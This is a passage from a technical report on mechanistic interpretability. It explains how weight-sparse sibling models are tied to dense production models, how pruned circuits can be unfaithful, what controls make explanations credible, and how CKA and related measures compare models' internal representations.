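4. They multiplied the change by a steering strength between 0 (no edit) and 1 (the full difference), added it to the dense model's activations and let the dense model finish.

In the first experiment, the channel was at the input to the sibling's last attention block and tracked the type of quotation mark. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. As the team steered the channel towards its value for a single quote, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

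The second experiment used another four-layer sibling, tied to the same dense model. In Python, a colon follows "while True", but a new line follows "return True". One channel at the input to this sibling's last MLP block was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. When the team replaced the channel's value on a "return True" line with its value from a "while True" line, the dense model became more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker than for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of how the dense model represents the end of the line.

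In two hand-picked cases, a channel that people could interpret in the sibling corresponded to something that affected the dense model's output. This shows that the method can work, but not how often, because the team chose channels that looked both important and meaningful. A developer would need the success rate over channels chosen at random, or over every channel in a circuit.

A researcher could probably also change the quotation mark without the sibling, by taking the difference between the dense model's own activations on the two prompts and adding it back. The sibling is useful if its edits are more precise than those of this simpler method, or if its circuit predicts something the simpler method doesn't. For instance, the sibling's quotation circuit has separate signals for the position and the type of the mark. If the dense model works the same way, removing either signal should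 make its choice of mark uncertain, but when only the type signal is removed, its attention should still go to the right place.

In a larger test of this kind, Hu and colleagues traced the reasoning model's use of "wait" and similar words to about 5,600 adapter features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features from the adapters more than halved response length, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its responses but slightly reduced accuracy. But the transfer was easier than it would be from a sibling, because the readable version had the reasoning model's own attention layers and only had to account for a change in the MLPs.

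Both teams measured the effect in the original model. This matters because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, comparing outputs can't show which of two mechanisms a model uses if both give the same outputs in every test. Editing the original puts it into a state it wouldn't otherwise have been in, which can distinguish mechanisms that ordinary inputs do not.

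### Why a close match on ordinary text can mislead

Every loss used to train a tied sibling is an average over its training text, so rare behaviour barely affects it. Suppose that on one token in a million, the production model is almost certain of a word that the sibling gives a probability of 1%. The divergence on that token is about ln(100), or 4.6, which is very large, but it adds less than 0.000005 to the average, so training does little to correct it.

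In an early demonstration, Friedman and colleagues simplified the internal representations of small transformers trained on controlled tasks, such as balancing brackets and completing code, and checked whether the simplified versions still behaved like the originals. One method was to keep only the top principal components, the few directions along which activations vary most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) recounts that such a version can be accurate on inputs like those in training but fail on harder ones. An explanation based on it would therefore look correct if tested only on inputs like the training data.

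An experiment in the same paper suggests why. A small network had learned two features of its input, one easy and one hard. When the team kept only two principal components of its activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. The hard feature accounted for little of the variation in the activations, so a method that keeps the directions with the most variation dropped it first. Translation error at a bridge has the same bias, since a feature with small activations adds little to it.

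High overall agreement can also hide the loss of what makes a model worth studying. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to small regression networks. Some surrogates agreed closely with their network but lacked its accuracy gains over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Language models trained by distillation, in which a student learns to copy a teacher's predictions, have similar gaps. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a student can perform well on new data and still disagree substantially with its teacher, and that compression can change a model's social biases without affecting standard scores. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) tested two families of models on four language tasks and found that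 the performance gap between teacher and student grows considerably on data unlike the training data.

A good sibling has to reproduce the production model's mistakes as well as its abilities, so their remedy would be a poor choice for training one. They paraphrase each training example and give it less weight if the teacher's answers change from one paraphrase to another, reasoning that such answers rely on superficial cues. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar question-answering data by about 15 percentage points on average. But it would also make a sibling less likely to copy the teacher's reliance on those cues, which may be what a developer is looking for.

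Tests of interpretable replacements, which stand in for parts of a model, show that the kind of unfamiliar input also matters. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that a fixed transcoder in GPT-2 Small changed the model's loss by 0.020 on company filings, 0.028 on web text from a different period and 0.047 on an adversarial set, so the change of subject did the least damage. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found interpretable replacements highly sensitive to deliberate attacks in five models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B. Training the replacements with formal verification in mind substantially reduced the problem. A sibling differs from its production model in every layer, so there is little reason to expect it to do better without similar training.

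This affects Gao and colleagues' plan to save compute by tying a sibling to a frontier model only on narrow tasks such as deception. The tie would cover the kinds of deception that the developer thought to include. A developer could add jailbreaks, gibberish and long conversations to the training inputs, but should leave out some kinds of unusual input to test whether the match extends to them.

A close match doesn't guarantee that the parts correspond, either. Korznikov and colleagues could test this because they knew the true neurons of their sparse children's-story model. They trained a transcoder to imitate one of its layers, with as many features as the layer had neurons. The imitation was nearly perfect, with a normalised error of 0.01, but when they matched each neuron's output vector to the closest one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was only 0.71 (1 means the same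 direction and 0 means unrelated). A sparse autoencoder, which only had to reconstruct the layer's output, scored 0.47.

In larger models, where nobody has the true answer, stability between training runs is a clue to whether a feature reflects the original model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of many of these transcoders, about half of the active features closely matched single neurons of the original model. Features of this kind tended to reappear in further runs with different seeds. The other features varied more between runs and did not respond to small input changes as the original MLP did. They often had clear meanings, so a readable feature may still be a product of one training run. A developer can guard against this by training a second set of bridges,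 or a second sibling, and keeping only the findings that appear in both.

### What happens when a sparse layer becomes dense

Bridges have to connect a model whose channels each have few functions to one whose units may have many. To see how the two kinds of unit relate, Korznikov and colleagues reversed the process and distilled a sparse layer into a dense one. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as in the sparse layer, to match the sparse layer's outputs on the same inputs, and reached a normalised error of 0.078.

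For each sparse neuron, the researchers then averaged the activations of the dense neurons over all inputs on which the sparse one fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Each dense neuron, in turn, drew 80% of its total from about 150 sparse neurons. These counts are consistent if there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one, since 20 × 8 = 160. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that promote body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

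These results help explain why a bridge uses whole matrices instead of pairing units one to one. Changing a single concept in the dense layer means adjusting some 20 neurons together, each of which also helps represent many other concepts. A linear decoder can do this if concepts combine roughly by addition, and to some extent they did. A dense neuron's weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control, though simple averaging still misses a good deal. Sparse neurons that often fired together also shared more dense neurons, so an edit to one concept could easily affect concepts that often occur with it.

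The experiment covered one layer of a five-layer model, in which a dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one. It shows how a dense layer can store sparse features, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same arrangement. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in large models serve one main function, a production model may mix far fewer concepts per neuron than this dense layer does.

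### Deriving a readable version from existing weights

Gao and colleagues' bridges require a new weight-sparse model, with its very high training cost. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the production model's weights instead. They replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A · B

The input passes through matrix A to a row of intermediate units, then through matrix B to the output. Each unit connects some of the inputs to some of the outputs, and researchers can switch it off to see what it does. A program finds A and B by alternately improving one while holding the other fixed, always keeping the number of nonzero weights within a set limit. The benefit comes from the sparsity. When Yan and colleagues split the same matrix exactly into two dense ones, they needed more connections to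 reproduce a behaviour.

A developer can fit A and B either by minimising the error in the layer's output on activations from sample text, or by minimising the difference between AB and the original weights W, which requires no text. With three quarters of the weights removed, the text-free version was closer to W, with a relative error of 0.37 against 0.42. The version fitted to text behaved more like the original on ordinary text, because it uses its limited connections for the directions that text uses most. A failure that depends on seldom-used directions could therefore be harder to find in the version fitted to text, so a developer looking for rare failures has reason to examine both.

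In most of their tests, Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Sparse weight decomposition reached the same loss as transcoders and another decomposition method with less than 1% of the data, and its circuits had fewer connections. The researchers replaced a whole model only in GPT-2 Small, where they decomposed all 48 attention and MLP matrices and removed about 68% of the weights. The small errors in each matrix added up, and the loss was 3.90. After they trained the remaining weights further, it fell to 3.44, about the same as for a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The decomposition used 21 million tokens in all, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from scratch.

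However, the extra training weakens the tie because it rewarded predicting text correctly rather than agreeing with the original GPT-2. Some of the improvement may therefore come from moving away from the model the decomposition was meant to explain. Training on the original's predictions would avoid this.

The result is also much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models. In their quotation circuit, the four main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network. The final matrix of each GPT-2 Small MLP has about 2.4 million weights, and in one of Yan and colleagues' experiments its decomposition had about 770 units. If 68% of the weights are zero, each unit has about 1,000 connections on average. Yan and colleagues inspected six units in a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They caution that a different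 starting point, sample of text or level of sparsity can give different units, and that the method may miss rare cases that matter for safety.

### What to check before relying on the tie

A developer with a tied sibling, or a version derived from the production model's weights, can measure how closely it matches that model before using it to draw conclusions.

1. Error at each bridge, in both directions and on text held out from training. One poor bridge can interrupt a circuit that passes through it, so an average over all of them isn't enough.
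2. Loss and divergence of hybrid passes, including mixtures that switch models several times, which training did not cover. This can rank two candidates differently from the first check. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a replacement built from the model's own neurons, with a small learned correction, reproduced its predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the activations less accurately.
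3. Agreement on unusual inputs, with separate results for each kind. The developer should also look for inputs that make the two models disagree, since a fixed test set contains only the problems that someone has already thought of.
4. The share of the production model's behaviour that the sibling leaves unexplained.

An exact match between a replacement model and the original can hide how much is still unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers can produce such a match for a single prompt. They keep the original model's attention patterns and add a correction at each layer for whatever the sparse features missed. The match is exact however little the features explain, so researchers should report how large the corrections are and how much the output changes without them.

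The share also depends on the measure. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a version of the reasoning model with the original MLPs and no adapters ranked a different next token first than the full reasoning model did 28.5% of the time. The best adapters reduced this to 9.2%, so about a third of the disagreement remained. Much of that was probably due to differences in training data, because a version with MLPs retrained without sparsity still differed 8.5% of the time. On reasoning benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain.

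Whichever measure a developer uses, the sibling's usefulness also depends on which behaviour is left unexplained. If 2% of behaviour is unexplained and spread evenly over all kinds of text, the sibling may still be a good guide to how the production model refuses requests, but not if that 2% includes most refusals. Reading the held-out tokens on which the two models disagree most will help show where the unexplained behaviour falls.

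## Checking that the sibling itself has been understood

If researchers misread the sibling, they carry the mistake to the production model, however closely the two models match. They may search the production model for a mechanism that neither model has. An explanation of the sibling therefore needs its own tests. Gao and colleagues ran several on their weight-sparse models, but later work shows that an explanation can pass the most common of these tests and still be wrong.

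### Finding a circuit by pruning

In each of Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks, a model trained on Python code has to choose between two continuations. In one task, a variable is defined as either a set or a string, and the model later has to follow the variable's name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. In another, it has to use a file's name to choose whether a program should open the file for reading or writing.

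To find the part of the model that does a task, the team deletes as many nodes as it can. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. Pruning gives each node i a number τ_i between −1 and 1, which determines whether the node stays:

output of node i = x_i if τ_i > 0, otherwise the mean of x_i

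Here x_i is the node's activation, and the mean is its average over the training text. A program adjusts every τ_i to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of keeping a node. A choice between keeping and deleting has no slope for the program to follow, so it borrows the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to work out which way to move each τ_i. The same nodes stay or go for all prompts and all tokens. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15). The team used 256 pruning runs for each pair of model and task to search for good settings.

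Mean ablation replaces a node's activation with its average, which removes its information about the current prompt but keeps its typical contribution. Setting the node to zero is simpler, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that this can push the model far from its normal states and cause effects unrelated to what the node does. Averages can also be abnormal. If a pair of activations always lies on a circle, its mean can be at the centre, where no real activation falls.

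A third method, activation patching, replaces a node's activation with its activation on a paired prompt that has the opposite answer. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores this way, but the resulting circuits were incomplete. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

Once pruning has produced a circuit, researchers ask whether it is sufficient (the model can do the task with everything else ablated) and necessary (the model fails without it). Arora and colleagues score sufficiency as

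(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is average performance and "nothing" means that every node is ablated. If the whole model gets 90% of answers right, the fully ablated model 50% and the circuit alone 86%, the score is 36/40, or 0.9. For necessity, researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest, and the result should be close to m(nothing). Arora and colleagues call the first score faithfulness, but it only measures whether the circuit can reproduce the model's performance. A circuit could do so by a different computation from the one in the intact model.

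Gao and colleagues' circuits passed both tests. At any given task loss, the circuits in their sparse and dense models differed roughly 16-fold in number of edges.

Counting edges favours the sparse model somewhat, because each node in a dense model has many more of them. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) illustrates this with a vision transformer that had 70% or 90% of its weights pruned after training. Its circuits then had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but their share of the model's remaining weights was no smaller than before. In most of the pruned models, circuits of equal accuracy had slightly more nodes than before pruning. Training a model to be sparse from the start may have a different effect, but a developer should report both edge and node counts.

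### The string-closing circuit

The clearest example is the circuit for closing a string, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far. The head gives more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query, then outputs a weighted average of other numbers from each token, called values.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
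2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so it matches the opening mark and little else. Suppose the match is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets e^6/(e^6 + 20), or about 95%, of the weight.
4. The head's output is therefore close to the value at the opening mark. Its sign shows which kind of mark it was, and the model predicts the same kind to close the string.

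Gao and colleagues then checked this description outside the task. To test whether the query is constant, they fixed it at one value on all kinds of training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. Fixing the query thus loses less than a fifth of what the head contributes. They also found that some of the circuit's nodes, but not all, have a single meaning across the training text.

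Understanding a circuit like this took a researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand. The team did this for three tasks, which it chose because their circuits looked simple, so these circuits are probably easier to read than most of the other 17.

### A circuit that predicts its own failure

The bracket-counting circuit, which chooses between one closing bracket and two, had to pass a harder test, because it predicted mistakes that nobody had yet looked for. The token for an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream, and an attention head adds these up into a single signal. This head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets the same weight and the head computes a plain average:

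depth signal ∝ b / n

Here b is the number of opening brackets so far and n is the number of tokens. A second head triggers two closing brackets only if the signal exceeds a threshold.

Ten tokens into the text, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 1/10 = 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if a long inner list brings the text to 50 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 2/50 = 0.04, and the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket. Extra opening brackets in a comment before a flat list could cause the reverse mistake by raising the average, so that the model closes the list with two.

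Gao and colleagues induced both this mistake and the one on long lists, where the errors varied with the strength of the depth signal. The unpruned model also made the long-list mistake, so pruning can't have caused it.

The drawing of this circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, omits a later attention layer that amplifies the depth signal. The team removed that layer and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. Gao and colleagues warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, so they replaced the later layer's contribution in the full model with a multiple of the earlier layer's. Loss on ordinary text rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution, so most of it was redundant. They say they are confident about the string circuit on its task and "reasonably confident" about this one.

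### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program and published the results on LessWrong. The models were very small, with only two layers, and the sparse ones had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. They learned from simple stories, and the tasks used ordinary English. On two tasks, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's. On the third, only two of the three sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes, and the gap was narrower. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but Drori found four signs that they didn't describe what the models were doing.

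Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the normal version, a model completes "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", or "she" if the name is female. Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, a pattern no model would have learned from stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for similar accuracy, but pruning should not have found any circuit for the nonsense task.

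In another case, an attention head in the original model attended mainly to the name, but after pruning it gave every token equal weight. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only values that were large on names and tiny elsewhere, so an average over all tokens was enough. Someone who studied only the circuit would have missed how the original model finds the name.

Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the pruned model. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. A researcher who relied on activations in the pruned model would have mislabelled these nodes.

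The fourth sign concerned new inputs. The task was to predict the final pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and during pruning the two names always had opposite genders. Two rules fit these examples. The correct one uses the gender of the first name, and the wrong one uses the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules disagree only when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it can't have been relying on the wrong rule. Drori ran pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the wrong rule and failed on same-gender sentences.

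Drori concludes that researchers should not judge their methods only by how small a circuit they find at a given loss. In the post, for example, Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. Drori later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Because Drori used zero ablation, the four results don't test Gao and colleagues' exact procedure.

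Drori says the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. A weight-sparse sibling may well be easier to understand than a dense model, even if this way of extracting its circuits is unreliable. The evidence for the bracket circuit is also stronger than a sufficiency score alone, because the predicted errors occurred in the unpruned model.

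### Ablations chosen to break the explanation

Gao and colleagues argued that any distortion from mean ablation was more likely to make circuits look too large than too small, because unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for nodes deleted at random, but pruning searches through a huge number of combinations and keeps whichever work best, so it could select the ones where unnatural activations help.

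Suppose node A adds 5 to the score of the right answer and node B subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so pruning can discard them as irrelevant, although deleting either one alone would change the score by 5. A commenter on Drori's post suspects that with enough nodes to choose from, pruning can get almost any result by deleting important nodes whose effects cancel out.

Drori found a related loophole in normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so this step amplifies what is left, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the original model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These larger circuits did better on same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another.

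The commenter proposes using a second program to choose which nodes outside the circuit to delete, instead of deleting them all at once. Researchers choose the nodes to keep, and the program searches for the combination of deletions among the rest that does the most damage. It would delete B and leave A, or the reverse, which would show that both matter. The program needs restrictions, such as having to use one combination for a whole batch of text, because otherwise it can break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise.

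Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this idea into a method for splitting a model's weights into simple parts. Any subset of parts that includes the important ones must be enough to reproduce the model's output. With 1,000 unimportant parts there are 2^1000 such subsets, too many to check, so the method tests random subsets and subsets chosen to do the most damage. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In a shorter summary, they say that testing the damaging subsets seemed important for finding the right parts, and that this casts some doubt on most other ways of finding circuits, which delete unimportant parts either at random or all at once.

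Researchers can also search for inputs that expose a circuit's failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model, and found that two of the three failed to match the model's behavior on their worst prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that small changes in how researchers ablate a model can greatly change a circuit's score. A score therefore means little unless the developer reports exactly how it ablated the model.

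Removing any large set of nodes does some harm, so testing whether a circuit is necessary requires its own control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the harm from removing each circuit with the harm from removing a random set of the same size, and with the harm from removing other tasks' circuits, in five dense models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Removing a circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks usually did more harm than removing a random set. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points under one of the two methods for finding circuits. These circuits were necessary mostly because they contained parts that every task needs.

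Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task. However, the neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A sparse sibling's circuits also consist of small units, so a developer should check how much the circuits vary between prompts.

Causal scrubbing is an even stricter standard. Swapping any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing must leave the model's behavior unchanged, and so must setting a supposedly irrelevant node to any value it takes on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard, and say that full confidence will ultimately require some version of it.

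### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also avoid pruning by studying what each weight does across all kinds of text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) automates this.

1. The program deletes one weight and records where the model's predictions change most.
2. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, as short Python functions. One rule might be "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
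3. The program restores the weight only where a rule applies, and measures how much of the damage this undoes. It then restores the weight only where the rule does not apply.

Suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, the rule has recovered 90% of the damage. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves a rise of 0.0009, the remaining text accounts for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.9, and a weight needs at least 0.75 to pass. A rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would recover all the damage without explaining anything.

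Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each rule on new text. The strictest test used ten separate samples, and a weight passed only if its average score was high and reliably better than chance.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
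| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures are shares of the nonzero weights that the study sampled. On the text used to write the rules, 12% of the weights in Pythia-70m, a small open language model, seemed to have an explanation, but almost none passed the strictest test. The gap between sparse and dense models widened as the tests got harder, which is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Those ranges correspond to the test on one new sample.

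Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. Some of them may have a clear role that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express. One weight in the string-closing circuit, for example, matters only inside an open string. A rule based only on the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, while a rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. The share of weights with reliable explanations also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although it was always higher for sparse models.

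The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and the new text was of the same kind as the old. Pruning also has an advantage over this method when two weights do the same job. Deleting either one alone may have almost no effect, so both can look unimportant.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. They had tested many locations in the brain without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, citing evidence that many methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

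One of its experiments used simple classifiers to tell from the activations of BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Information in the words can survive a pass through random layers, so finding it in a model's activations does not show that training put it there. Some results do pass this control. In a similar experiment on the locations of places, the last layers of a trained model clearly beat the random copies.

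Correcting the statistics will not solve every case, because a network may have several mechanisms that are each enough to produce its behaviour. In the paper's minimal example, two units, A and B, both copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone is a sufficient circuit, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie. Ablating A to test whether it is necessary does not change the output, because B still copies X.

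Researchers can distinguish the rival circuits by setting one unit at a time while X is 0. Setting either A or B to 1 changes the output, so a circuit that leaves out either unit makes a wrong prediction. In a real sibling, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations. If several circuits fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

### Controls that make an explanation credible

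A developer can start by running its circuit-finding method on a nonsense task, with the same settings as for the real task, and comparing the sizes of the two circuits. If they are about the same size, finding a small circuit for the real task is little evidence that the developer has understood the sibling. In Drori's test, the nonsense circuit was about three times as large as the real one.

Next, the developer can apply the method to random versions of the sibling with the same architecture and the same number of nonzero weights. It helps to include some that keep the trained token embeddings, because these already hold much information about each word. If the real sibling scores higher than all of 20 random versions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This takes little compute for a small sibling, since the random versions need no training.

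Repeating the pruning with different seeds shows how much the circuit depends on chance. The developer should compare which nodes each run keeps and how its circuit behaves on inputs outside the task. Agreement between runs does not prove that the circuit is right, because many of Drori's runs found the same wrong rule. Each node's activations should also mean the same thing in the intact sibling as in the pruned one.

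The most informative control is to predict, before looking, how the unpruned sibling will behave on new inputs where rival explanations disagree. For example, a few same-gender sentences could distinguish Drori's two rules, which no number of opposite-gender sentences could do. Correctly predicting a surprising mistake is especially convincing, because an explanation merely fitted to correct answers would be unlikely to predict it.

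## Measuring how alike two models are inside

Even when researchers understand a sibling well, they still have to find out whether the production model resembles it. An easy way to start is to give both models the same texts, record their activations and calculate how similar the two sets are. Some researchers have concluded from such scores that capable models all come to represent the world in much the same way. If so, a sibling might resemble its production model without any special effort. However, part of the evidence for this convergence was an artifact of how researchers calculated the scores.

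### Three measures of similarity

Two models usually have different numbers of neurons, in no particular order, so comparing their activations one by one makes little sense. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applied to neural networks, compares how the two models relate the same texts to one another.

1. Record both models' activations on the same n texts, and subtract each unit's average.
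2. For every pair of texts i and j, multiply the two sets of activations unit by unit and add up the results. Call the total K_ij in the first model and L_ij in the second. It is large when a model represents the two texts similarly.
3. Compare the two tables of totals:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The sums run over all pairs, including each text paired with itself. The result ranges from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. If each model had only one unit, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two units.

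CKA stays the same when the activations are rotated or all scaled by the same factor. Suppose a sibling has one unit for the type of quotation mark and another for bracket depth, while a dense model has one unit for the sum of these two signals and another for their difference. The second arrangement is a rotated and enlarged version of the first, so CKA is 1. This invariance is convenient for comparing a readable model with an unreadable one, but a perfect score does not show that any single unit matches.

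CKA does change if one direction is stretched more than the others. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, ignores such stretching and every other reversible linear change. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) questions whether a measure should ignore so much, since some of these changes affect how a network behaves.

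Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses less information. For each text i, researchers find the k texts closest to it in the first model, A_i, and the k closest in the second, B_i. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |A_i ∩ B_i| / k

If k is 10 and three of a text's neighbours are the same in both models, that text contributes 0.3. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, which of them is closest, and how the texts that are not neighbours are arranged.

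Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes, researchers run the first layers of one model, pass the output through a simple learned map, and feed the result into the later layers of another model. If the combined model performs well, the two models have compatible representations at that point. In early experiments on image-recognition networks, the first layers were easier to interchange than later ones. The hybrid passes that train a bridge are a form of stitching.

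Stitching ignores any difference that the map can undo and any information that the later layers don't use. It can also overstate similarity, because a map trained only to produce correct final answers may give the second model activations unlike any it normally has. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that such a test can rate other layers as more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. The paper favours training the map to reproduce the second model's own activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this is too strict, because it penalises errors that have no effect on later layers, and instead trains the map so that those layers behave as they normally do. With either method, a developer should also stitch from an untrained network, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation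 Alignment* (2025) suggests as a way to measure how much of the task the map has learned to do by itself.

### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They compared 78 vision models using mKNN and found that models that did well on more tasks were more alike.

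They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. If the two models are alike inside, pictures that are neighbours in the vision model should have captions that are neighbours in the language model. This was true more often for language models that were better at predicting text.

Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for convergence. One is that the more tasks a model must handle, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Another is that a larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to and that different measures give inconsistent results.

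Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives limited support to research on siblings. Weak vision models varied much more in their representations than strong ones did. A sibling with sparse weights is much weaker than its production model, so the hypothesis gives less reason to expect a match between them than between two frontier models.

### How unrelated models can look alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that raw similarity scores tend to rise with the models' width (how many numbers represent each input) and depth, even when the models have nothing in common.

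The effect of width is easy to work out for pure noise. Suppose two models of width d produce, on n texts, independent random activations with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. A text paired with itself gives a total of about d in each model, because squares are always positive.
2. Two different texts give a total of around √d, positive or negative, because most of the terms cancel out.
3. In the numerator of CKA, the n self-pairs contribute about d² each. The other products are as often negative as positive, so they roughly cancel.
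4. In the denominator, the numbers are squared and can't cancel. The self-pairs contribute nd² and the roughly n² other pairs contribute about d each.

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

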